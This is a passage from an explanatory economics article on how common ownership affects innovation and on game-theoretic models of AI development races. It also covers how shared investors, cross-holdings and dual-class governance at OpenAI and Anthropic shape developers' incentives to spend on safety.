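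Gibbon and Schain also report that Kini and co-authors found the opposite for listed American companies, where common ownership raised investment on average, and more so in industries with large spillovers. Their measure of investment included equipment and acquisitions as well as research, so a rise could come from companies buying one another. *Institutional shareholding, common ownership and productivity*, an OECD working paper that compares several countries, finds a negative correlation between productivity and common ownership within an industry, though not always a significant one, and suggests weaker competition as a possible reason.

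### The same shareholdings, measured differently

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure common ownership. Chen and colleagues used an overlap index, which multiplies each investor's stakes in two companies and adds up the products. This is the numerator of κ. Chiao and co-authors used MHHI delta, an industry-wide index that multiplies the κ between each pair of rivals by their market shares and adds up the results.

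The three measures can move in different directions. In the next table, companies A and B are the only firms in a market. A fund holds 5% of each, and all other shareholders are too small to count unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Overlap index | κ of A toward B | MHHI delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B have equal sales | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The fund's stakes double to 10% | 0.0100 | 1 | 0.50 |
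| A founder holds 40% of A | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.25 |
| A grows to 90% of sales | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.18 |

The overlap index depends on the size of the fund's stakes but does not account for the founder, who could easily outvote the fund. A study that uses this index may therefore count a company as strongly influenced by common owners even if a single shareholder controls it. κ drops almost to zero when there is a founder, but without one it has the same value whether the fund owns 5% or 50% of each company.

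MHHI delta is particularly problematic for research on innovation because innovation can change the index by shifting market shares. If A makes a discovery and takes customers from B, the index falls from 0.50 to 0.18, even though ownership of the firms hasn't changed. A researcher who sees successful innovation alongside low measured common ownership might then wrongly conclude that common ownership discourages innovation. This could explain part of the negative association that Chiao and co-authors found. Other markets could also produce the opposite error, since the index rises if the smaller of two firms innovates and catches up with the larger.

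Omitting owners from the data also causes errors. American institutions that manage at least $100 million must report their holdings, but individual shareholders often do not appear in that data. Antón and colleagues therefore added information on other large shareholders. If they had missed the founder in the table, they would have calculated a κ of 1 instead of 0.015.

Better data are becoming available for other countries. Khoo (2026), in *Discussion*, comments on a new data set by Antón, Ederer and two co-authors, which covers 61,649 companies in 49 countries from 2005 to 2019. The four researchers checked by hand for controlling owners that commercial databases miss, such as the Quandt family at BMW, and traced about 800 Chinese state-owned companies through their subsidiaries. The data set records who owns what, and the researchers make no claims about cause and effect.

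### European manufacturers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from listed American companies. Gibbon and Schain instead studied 7,229 large European manufacturers, only about 5% of them listed, from 2005 to 2016. They treated each industry in each country as a separate market and looked at what happened when an institutional investor first held shares in two competitors there. For comparison, they used markets where this never happened.

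Investors may choose markets that are already innovative, so Gibbon and Schain used characteristics such as size, age, productivity and past patents to estimate each company's chance of being in a market that was about to gain common owners. They then gave more weight to companies whose experience was unusual for their characteristics. For example, a company with a 20% chance counted as five companies if its market did gain common owners and as 1.25 if it did not. After this adjustment, companies in markets that gained common owners were similar to the others on the measured characteristics.

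Across all companies in the affected markets, innovation did not change significantly. But among companies that shared an investor with a competitor, citation-weighted patents rose by 9.6% in the quarter of industries with the largest technological spillovers. Across all industries, the increase for these companies was between 5% and 6%, and only weakly significant.

As the theory predicts, the increase was concentrated in technologically advanced industries. It was about 20% in a group that includes drugs, computers and aircraft, and 17% in one that includes chemicals, machinery and cars. It was close to zero in industries such as food, textiles and furniture.

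Gibbon and Schain also examined outsiders, the competitors in which the common owners held no stake. The outsiders' patents did not change significantly on average, although the estimates were positive where spillovers were small and negative where they were large. López and Vives's model does not cover outsiders because it assumes that all firms share owners.

The markup, which is the price divided by the cost of producing one more item, rose by 3.3% in the same high-spillover industries, the 25% with the largest spillovers. This result is close to the middle region of López and Vives's model, where common ownership increases research but customers still buy less. Markups can also rise because research lowers costs and companies keep the savings, but the estimated increase remained when Gibbon and Schain accounted for changes in productivity.

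The patent results may overstate the influence of common ownership. In an average year, only 2.3% of the companies shared an institutional owner with a competitor, counting stakes of any size. The weighting can correct only for characteristics in the data, not for investors' private knowledge of which companies are close to a breakthrough.

Gibbon and Schain studied different companies and countries from Antón and colleagues, and used different methods, but their results were similar. Both studies found little or no effect across all companies combined, and a positive association with innovation where companies could learn from one another.

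### Which investors make a difference

The studies also differ in which investors they count. Chen and colleagues ignored holdings below 0.5% of a company, He and Huang looked at large blocks of shares, and Antón and colleagues included founders and other large shareholders. An effect that depends on influential investors might not show up in a study that counts all investors.

Borochin, Yang and Zhang (2018), in *Common Ownership Types and Their Effects on Innovation and Competition*, used mergers between financial institutions to compare types of investor. Common ownership by investors who held few companies for a long time led to more patents and more citations from other companies. They also found an opposing effect, and Antón and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the direction of the effect depends on the type of investor.

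This difference makes sense because an investor with a few large holdings can learn what each company is working on, and one who stays for years can wait for research to produce results. Geng and colleagues' earlier patent work was consistent with this. Such investors may also be better at picking companies that are about to innovate, but the use of mergers makes that explanation less likely here.

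The BlackRock deal mostly changed the holdings of a very large, diversified manager. Its weak effects may not be a good guide to those of a technology fund with board seats and only a few companies.

### A different kind of research

Common ownership may also affect what companies work on, even if total spending and the number of patents stay the same. Chen and colleagues classified patents by how much they drew on knowledge that was new to the company. They called a patent exploitative if at least 80% of its citations were to the company's own patents or to patents the company had cited in the previous five years, and exploratory if at least 80% were to other patents.

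After a merger between investors, the share of exploitative patents at the affected companies rose by 2.4 percentage points, compared with an average share of about 15%. The share of exploratory patents fell by about half as much, but this change was not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues argue that common owners should prefer improving existing products to launching new ones, because improvements take fewer customers from rivals.

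The rise in exploitative patents could also partly reflect learning between companies instead of a retreat from new products. Kostovetsky and Manconi found that companies with common owners cite one another's patents more. If a company keeps citing the same commonly owned neighbors, more of its later patents will count as exploitative, because they build on patents it has cited before.

Emmens, Hutschenreiter and colleagues (2026), in *From Shares to Machines*, studied another change in direction, toward automation. They argue that common owners care about competition for workers as well as for customers. When a company hires, it pushes up local wages, which raises other employers' costs. If it shares owners with those employers, its managers count part of those costs as their own and have more reason to replace workers with machines.

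Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people at $50,000 a year, and hiring one more would raise everyone's pay in the area by $5 a year. The new worker would cost the factory $55,000, made up of $50,000 in wages and $5,000 in raises for its existing staff. A nearby company with 2,000 workers would have to pay another $10,000. With κ = 0.2, the factory's managers count $2,000 of that as their own cost, which brings the total to $57,000. They would now buy a machine that does the same work for $56,000 a year, which would have been too expensive under separate ownership.

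If two companies with a common owner hired in different cities, one company's decision to automate would not affect the other's wages, so common ownership would make no difference. To test this, Emmens and colleagues studied 53 mergers between investors from 1990 to 2010, separating companies that came to share owners with local employers from those that came to share owners only with employers elsewhere. They identified automation patents using software that classifies patents by their text and matches human readers' classifications about 80% of the time.

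In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Emmens and colleagues estimate that gaining common owners with local employers raised a company's chance of producing an automation patent in a given year by 3.79 percentage points. In a summary of the work, they describe this as an increase of about 9% over the usual chance of 43%. Employment growth fell by about 3.8 percentage points a year, a large drop given that the median company in the sample grew by about 4%. Neither effect appeared when the companies hired in different areas.

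The comparison between areas makes it less likely that investors had picked companies that were about to automate, because the same increase should then have appeared where companies did not compete for workers. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because the April 2026 version of the paper had estimated an increase of 22.7 percentage points, six times as much. The group without local overlap was also much smaller in that version, with 267 affected observations compared with 764, so it was less likely to reveal a modest effect.

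Most of the additional patents were for ways to make existing products with less labor rather than for new automated products such as household robots. Other kinds of patents did not increase. Emmens and colleagues did not separate companies by how close their technologies or products were, and they note that the effects of learning and rivalry on those other patents may have canceled out.

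## Models of an AI race when developers share profits

In a patent race, the losers miss a prize but suffer no other harm. In models of AI development, a developer can also go faster by spending less on safety, and an accident harms its rivals along with everyone else. Common owners therefore have two reasons to want a developer to be careful. By rushing, it takes the prize from other companies they own, and an accident could destroy those companies too.

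These models usually compare separate developers with developers that merge or maximize their joint profit. Merging and maximizing joint profit both correspond to a profit weight κ of 1. The numbers below for κ between 0 and 1 are worked examples that add the profit weight to the models' own payoffs.

### Enmity and the profit weight

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and later work builds on it. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is low, teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety is an effective way to win.

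A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If the teams are companies and the losers earn nothing, enmity translates directly into the profit weight. A company values its own success at 1 and a rival's at κ, so 1 − e = κ, or

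e = 1 − κ.

Separate ownership is then the case of maximum enmity.

To see how enmity affects safety, suppose that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e, but only if the AI is safe, so the gain is es/μ per unit of safety given up. The cost is a higher chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives s = μ/(en), so

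risk of disaster = 1 − μ/[n(1 − κ)],

or zero where this formula would give a negative number. With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk is 75% under separate ownership and 50% when κ is 0.5, and it disappears once κ reaches 0.75.

A developer that loses the race may still have a valuable business. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, suggests that firms may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming second is not so bad, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy. If the loser keeps a business worth half the prize, enmity is 0.5 even with separate owners, and a κ of 0.5 lowers it to 0.2.

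Common ownership helps much less when teams know how capable they are. The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the same two teams.

| Profit weight κ | Risk if no capabilities are known | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 81% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 70% | 19% |

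When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety to keep up, and the teams' scores end up close together. A team can then overtake many possible rivals by cutting safety slightly further, so even a weak preference for winning keeps safety low. When all capabilities are known, the size of the leading team's lead limits how safe it can be without being overtaken.

Investors with stakes in several developers may also pass information between them, as venture capital firms do. In this example, common ownership with a κ of 0.2 lowers the risk from 75% to 69% if the teams don't know one another's capabilities, but raises it to 79% if they learn them.

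### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

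Suppose an industry has 1,000 researchers. If they all work for one firm, the only benefit of moving a researcher from safety to speed is that AGI arrives sooner. If two firms employ 500 each, the same move also improves a firm's chance of beating its rival, so both firms move more people to speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. The danger therefore comes from less careful development as well as from AGI arriving sooner.

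The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, the risk is so high that achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race.

For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and a catastrophe costs each firm 300. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the winner expects 80 − 60 = 20. If more competition raises the risk to 30%, the winner expects 70 − 90 = −20. But a firm that lets its rival win expects −90, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Each firm therefore prefers winning to losing, although both would be better off if neither continued. In an article about the paper, the public policy school UChicago Harris (2026) suggests that this helps explain why the leaders of some AI companies warn about the technology while continuing to develop it.

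The critical size also determines how giving each firm more resources affects risk. AGI always arrives sooner, but with few firms the risk can fall, because they can put more into safety as well as speed. With many firms, the risk rises. Limits on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few developers.

Consolidation can improve welfare in some of the cases that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues examine. Their single-firm result applies most directly to common ownership, where it corresponds to κ = 1. In the numerical example, owners with equal stakes in both firms would expect a combined loss of 110 whichever firm won, so they would want neither firm to continue at that level of risk. A merger that leaves out some competitors differs because the merged firm still gives those competitors no weight.

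Partial consolidation could increase the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that all developers release a system and that the least restrained one determines the risk to everyone. In this model, a single developer is safest, but two can be the most dangerous number, because with more rivals, loosening restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins.

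Suppose winning is worth half as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and each developer's chance of winning is proportional to the power of its system. Each of three rivals would accept a fall of about 0.095% in everyone's chance of survival to make its system 1% more powerful. If two of them merged, the two remaining rivals would each accept 0.100%. If all three stayed separate but had a κ of 0.5 toward one another, each would accept only 0.024%. Under these assumptions, shared ownership makes the developers more careful, while a merger makes them slightly more reckless.

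### How much slower a partly shared race would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) numerically models a race among three AI companies, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to make later systems less dangerous.

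Gan measures a company's impatience by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before the company will accept the delay. The danger is a sum of monthly hazard rates, and a catastrophe at any one company wipes out the value of all three. Companies that maximize joint profit accept a month's delay if it lowers this sum by 0.25 percentage points, which offsets a month's interest. Separate companies require about 8.3 points because each wants to improve its own chance of winning and counts only its own share of the loss from a catastrophe.

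Common ownership weakens both motives. With three companies that give one another's profits a weight of κ, Gan's equations give the required reduction in danger, in percentage points per month, as

[0.75 + 7.5(1 − κ)] / (1 + 2κ).

The 7.5 comes from taking the prize from rivals, and common ownership shrinks it. The bottom of the fraction grows because managers also count what the other two companies would lose in a catastrophe. (Gan uses the letter κ for something else, namely how strongly an early arrival affects the chance of winning.)

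The values of κ in the next table are those at which this formula matches a case that Gan has already solved.

| Profit weight κ | Danger a month's delay must remove (points) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race (months) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 0.23 | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 0.42 | 2.8 | 3% | 37 | 33% |
| 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.3% | 55 | 12% |
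| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Raising the profit weight κ to just 0.23 removes more than a third of the risk in this model, whereas a similar weight in Armstrong and colleagues' model lowered it by only a few percentage points.

The table describes a scenario, not a forecast. The 75% figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that separate companies would spend half their computing power on capability. When he starts from a 25% risk instead, maximizing joint profit lowers it to 3.8%. The benefit also depends on safety research making progress during the delay. Without it, slowing down would only lengthen the time in which an accident could happen, and even companies with the same owners would have no reason to do it.

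The two papers differ on how much one company can achieve alone. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors respond only partly. If one of the three companies cuts its capability spending to the joint-profit level, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three cut back.

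### When the rival would go ahead anyway

In Gan's model, a company that slows down always removes some danger. Partial common ownership can do much less when a rival would create the same danger anyway.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two developers that each decide whether to release a new AI system now or test it first and release it later. Releasing it shows whether it is safe. An unsafe system causes an accident, after which the developer withdraws it. A developer that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives.

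Suppose the systems have a 55% chance of being unsafe, any flaws are common to both, and testing would always detect them. A safe system earns $100 million in each of two periods, and an accident costs $100 million in liability. Developers that release at the same time split the profits and the liability, while one that releases first keeps 80% of the market. Their expected profits, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

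| Decision | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Only A releases now | 26 | 9 |
| Both release now | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Under separate ownership, each developer does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release untested systems and earn less than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. It is more likely when the first developer to release keeps a larger share of the market. It is also more likely when the two systems are similar, because both are then more likely to be safe and to compete later, which makes a head start more valuable.

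With common owners, if A expects B to wait, A values waiting at 22.5 + 22.5κ and releasing now at 26 + 9κ, so it waits if κ is above about 0.26. But if A expects B to release now, it values doing the same at 17.5 + 17.5κ and waiting at 9 + 26κ. Releasing now is better by 8.5(1 − κ), which is positive for any κ below 1. Waiting would only give B more of the market and would not prevent the accident, because B would release a system with the same flaws.

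When the profit weight κ is above 0.26, there are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both developers wait and one in which both release now. Which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do, and κ does not determine those expectations. Choi and colleagues attribute the early releases in such a case to the fear of missing out.

The same problem appears in Polborn's model. If one developer imposes no restrictions, the others cannot reduce the risk by being careful, so they drop their restrictions too. Partial common ownership does not rule out this outcome, because developers prefer their own victory to a rival's for any κ below 1.

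*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which developers deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The size of the catastrophe does not affect their timing, because they would suffer it no matter who deployed first. The paper concludes that sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first.

Prize-sharing and common ownership can have different effects, although they sound similar. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) gives payoffs that can be used to compare them. The first developer to deploy pays the cost of deployment, and the second receives a share of the prize. Suppose the prize is 100, deployment costs 10, the chance of success is one half, and failure costs each developer 100. If the second developer receives 10% of the prize, the first has an expected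 payoff of −15 and the second −45, so both want to be first.

If the second developer's share rises above 40%, being second becomes more attractive, because that developer receives almost as much revenue without paying to deploy. A higher κ does not have this effect, because the managers count the same share of the other developer's costs as of its revenue. Going first remains better by 30(1 − κ) until κ = 1, when the managers become indifferent about who goes first and can choose not to deploy at all.

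As in the earlier models of patent races and market entry, partial common ownership does more to slow development than to hold back a finished system when a rival is about to release its own.

### Learning from a rival's accident

Common owners may also want a developer to release a system earlier. When testing is unreliable, each developer in Choi and colleagues' model wants the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Both may wait, even though their joint profit would be higher if at least one released its system.

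In another example, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 60%, each developer's test catches 77% of unsafe systems, and the first developer keeps 55% of the market. The other assumptions are the same. If both wait, each expects a profit of $8 million. If only A releases now, it expects $2 million, but B expects $18 million because it can learn from what happens to A.

With separate owners, neither developer releases its system first. With common owners, once κ exceeds 0.6, A values what B would learn from a release enough to go first. The two developers' combined profit rises from $16 million to $20 million, but the chance of an accident rises from 24% to 60%, and the public bears part of that risk.

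This is the spillover effect from the earlier models of research, except that developers learn whether a product is dangerous. It promotes safety if developers can share test results without releasing the product. In Choi and colleagues' model, however, test results stay private, and a developer learns about its rival's system only when the rival releases it.

### Less hostile rivals and better safety research

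*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries that compete to deploy a risky technology, such as a military use of AI. Each country learns more about the technology over time and chooses when to deploy it and whether to use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better.

In this model, more enmity never reduces the risk and sometimes increases it. A country that is behind but still capable may cut corners if it regards its rival's victory as a disaster. If the two countries are less hostile, it waits rather than cutting corners, unless it catches up. A close race between less hostile countries is therefore more dangerous than one with a clear leader, but if the follower is hostile and capable, the risk can fall when it catches up.

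Countries do not have shareholders, so these results apply to companies only by analogy. If a higher κ works like lower enmity, a developer that has fallen behind would have less reason to take risks to overtake a rival with the same owners. It would gain less by winning, and its owners would lose less if the rival won.

But Stafford and colleagues find that advances in safety are more likely to backfire when enmity is low. Less hostile countries avoid the most powerful versions of the technology, which are dangerous. A modest safety improvement can make one of those versions just safe enough to tempt these countries, which may raise the overall risk. More hostile countries are already willing to use the dangerous versions, so the same improvement is more likely to reduce the risk.

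If common owners fund safety research, their companies might therefore use some of the improvement to move faster, but the research can still reduce risk overall. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25% leads racing companies to increase their capability spending from 50% to 75%, yet the risk falls from 75% to 54%. For companies that maximize joint profit, the risk falls from about 6% to 4%.

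### Harm that the owners do not bear

Even with κ = 1, developers count only what an accident would cost the companies they share owners with. In Choi and colleagues' model, this cost is the developers' legal liability, which may be much less than the harm to society. The owners also ignore the benefit to customers, so their decision could be too reckless or too cautious.

Choi and colleagues show that private and social incentives agree when the ratio of total harm to liability equals the ratio of total benefit to profit. In the example with unreliable tests, if customers gain as much from a safe system as the developers earn, the total benefit is twice the profit. If an accident does $300 million of harm, the harm is three times the developers' $100 million liability. Releasing now instead of waiting then raises the developers' joint profit by $4 million, so developers with κ = 1 would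 do it, but it makes society $28 million worse off. If their liability were $150 million, both ratios would equal two and they would wait.

Common ownership can reduce what developers gain at one another's expense, while liability makes them pay for harm to other people. Liability is limited, however, because a company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested.

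Gan's joint-profit benchmark also leaves out losses beyond the companies' own value, so its 6% risk of catastrophe is the best level for the owners. People who would lose much more than the owners in a catastrophe, but no more from delay, would want even slower development. Customers who expect large benefits might want it faster. The model therefore does not identify the best speed for society.

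Owners with broad portfolios might take more of the harm into account, because an AI accident could also damage the banks, airlines and shops they own. Suppose that a precaution costs AI developers $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. The accident would destroy $20 billion of the developers' value and do $500 billion of harm to everyone else. With κ = 1 among the developers, their managers value the precaution at 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, and reject it. If the owners also held companies that would bear $100 billion of the other harm, and the managers gave those losses full weight, they would value the precaution at $1.2 billion and accept it. The managers would still ignore the remaining $400 billion of harm, including any harm to people who own no shares.

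## Who owns several AI developers, and how much say they have

In the AI race models of Gan and of Choi and colleagues, giving rivals' profits a weight κ of about a quarter can make a large difference. Whether real developers give rivals' profits that much weight depends on how much of each company the same investors own and how closely managers follow those investors' interests.

### Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic

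Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct competitors because they saw it as a conflict of interest. But at least 95 investors have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, according to *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*, a September 2026 New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer based on PitchBook data. These investors make up about 41% of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and 32% of Anthropic's roughly 300, and include Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Coatue.

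The number of investors is a poor guide to κ because the formula multiplies each investor's stakes in the two companies. If each of the 95 investors owned 0.1% of each company, a stake worth about $1 billion per company at recent valuations, together they would add 95 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000095 to the numerator. A single investor with 10% of each company would add 0.01, about a hundred times as much.

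Most venture firms' stakes are probably closer to the first case. Facebook had raised $2.4 billion when it went public in 2012, and the venture firm Accel owned 11.4% of the company. Anthropic raised more than $130 billion before its listing, and most venture firms can't supply a large share of that amount.

OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap. In 2024, it asked the investors in a $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing four rivals: Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, the search company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had started. The Information reported that the request was not binding and carried no penalty, and one large investor said OpenAI's objection alone would not stop them from backing a rival. Judging by the later count, many investors backed rivals anyway.

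### The largest shareholders

A few technology companies own much more. After Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google owned 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, but a cap on its holding currently prevents this.

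OpenAI is still private. It ruled out a 2026 listing, citing concerns about AI safety, and now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's at 26%. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank owns about 13%, according to the Chinese news report *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (每经网, 2026). Amazon owns roughly 5%, according to a *Financial Times* figure repeated in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

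The figures for Microsoft and the foundation may be out of date. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If Microsoft owned 27% before that and bought nothing more, its stake would have fallen to about 23%.

Amazon therefore has a substantial stake in both companies. Under proportional control, it adds 0.146 × 0.05 = 0.0073 to the numerator of κ in either direction. Counting only the shareholders named above, the denominator is 0.146² + 0.134² = 0.039 for Anthropic and 0.27² + 0.26² + 0.13² + 0.05² = 0.16 for OpenAI. Anthropic's weight on OpenAI's profit would be about 0.19, and OpenAI's weight on Anthropic's about 0.05. Microsoft also bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If it owned 1% of Anthropic, the two weights would rise to 0.25 and 0.06.

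Based on these rough estimates, which leave out many smaller holders, Anthropic's weight could be about as large as the race models require. OpenAI's appears much too small, partly because OpenAI has big shareholders with little or no stake in Anthropic.

Both weights could rise as index funds buy shares in the two AI developers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street will probably own large stakes in both once OpenAI has listed too. In *Common Ownership Around the World*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2026) calculate an average κ of about 0.52 between companies in the largest third of listed American firms in 2019. Across all listed American firms the average was 0.16, and these three managers accounted for about 85% of that.

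### When the shareholder is also a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so their stakes are cross-ownership as well. Google's managers therefore have a reason to count a dollar of Anthropic's profit as about 13 cents of Google's profit. The figure is about 15 cents for Amazon's stake in Anthropic, about 5 cents for its stake in OpenAI, and as much as 27 cents for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

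These weights don't require influence over Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google's own managers decide how hard its Gemini models compete with Claude. They are probably the most reliable profit weights among AI developers. They apply in only one direction, since Anthropic does not receive a share of Google's profit.

The stakes may still do little to restrain the companies that hold them. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) describes them as hedges on the technology companies' own AI work and as a way to counter competitors' similar deals. A company that buys shares in a rival as insurance loses less if the rival wins the race, but it may also feel freer to take risks with its own models.

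### Shares with different numbers of votes

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, in which one class has more votes per share than the other, so a shareholder's voting power can differ from its stake. This lets founders sell most of the company and keep control of it. For example, the controlling shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet, own about 6% of its shares but have 58% of the votes.

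To allow for this, one replaces each investor's stake in firm A with its share of A's votes, v_A, wherever the stake stands for influence:

κ = Σ (v_A × s_B) / Σ (v_A × s_A).

Suppose a founder owns 13% of firm A but has 60% of the votes. An investment fund owns 10% of A and 10% of its rival B, and all other shareholders are too small to count. With proportional control, A's weight on B's profit is 0.01/(0.13² + 0.1²) = 0.37. But the fund actually has only 4.6% of A's votes, because all the ordinary shareholders together have 40%. The weight becomes

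(0.046 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.13 + 0.046 × 0.1) = 0.06.

B's weight on A's profit stays the same, because it depends on who votes at B.

Khoo did this calculation for Meta and Amazon, both of which develop AI models. Meta's weight on Amazon's profit falls from 0.301 to 0.047 when shareholders' influence is measured by their votes instead of their stakes, because Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Amazon's weight on Meta's profit remains 0.443. Large funds own shares in both companies, but only Amazon has much reason to compete less aggressively with the other. Khoo describes dual-class firms like Meta as "commonly owned" without being common owners.

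Correcting for actual votes makes little difference for the average large company. When Khoo added 30 companies with several share classes back into the S&P 500 data, the average κ was 0.696 with proportional control and 0.657 with actual votes. The correction matters more for AI because two of the leading developers, Alphabet and Meta, have several share classes. Researchers often drop such companies from their data, so averages from those studies are a poor guide to how AI developers behave.

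Even counting votes doesn't settle how much influence a shareholder has. In one of Khoo's simulations, also with a founder who has 13% of the shares and 60% of the votes, κ ranges from 0 to 0.71 depending on how one converts shareholdings into control. The low figures come from assuming that someone with a majority of the votes decides everything. Such a founder would win a contested vote, but may still listen to other shareholders when the company needs outside money or to keep the share price high.

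### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic goes further than most dual-class companies. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares, three of which have no claim on the company's profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
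| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain matters | No |

Anthropic's shareholders elect three of its seven directors in the general vote, which the founders can decide alone. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects the other four. Existing trustees choose new ones, and Anthropic intends trustees to have no financial interest in the company. Shareholders who own both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore cannot elect any of Anthropic's directors without the support of the founders or the trust.

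All of Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N, as are the shares Microsoft bought in the private sale. If influence depends on votes, Amazon and Microsoft's contribution to Anthropic's weight on OpenAI falls from as much as 0.25 to zero. Class N shares generally become Class A when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a sale by Amazon to index funds would return votes to common owners. But the Class A shares would still have only 49.9% of the general vote.

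The formula does not apply to the trust, which has no claim on the profits of Anthropic or, through Anthropic, of anyone else. If the trustees made every decision, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be zero. The trustees are instead guided by Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Trustees who took that purpose seriously might care about an accident at OpenAI regardless of who owns OpenAI's shares.

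Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from an earlier version of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Whether the founders or the trust have control, outside investors have little formal power.

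### Who controls OpenAI

Microsoft may be OpenAI's largest shareholder, but Pritchard notes that of the two largest holders, only the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) confirms that a restructuring left the nonprofit in control of OpenAI's business.

If the foundation decided everything and owned no shares in Anthropic, OpenAI would place zero weight on Anthropic's profit, compared with about 0.05 under proportional control. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation has a large financial interest in its company, with shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. On financial grounds alone, it would want OpenAI to win as much as an owner with no shares in rival developers would. A nonprofit can have other aims, but common ownership would not be the reason it pursued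 them.

### Influence without votes

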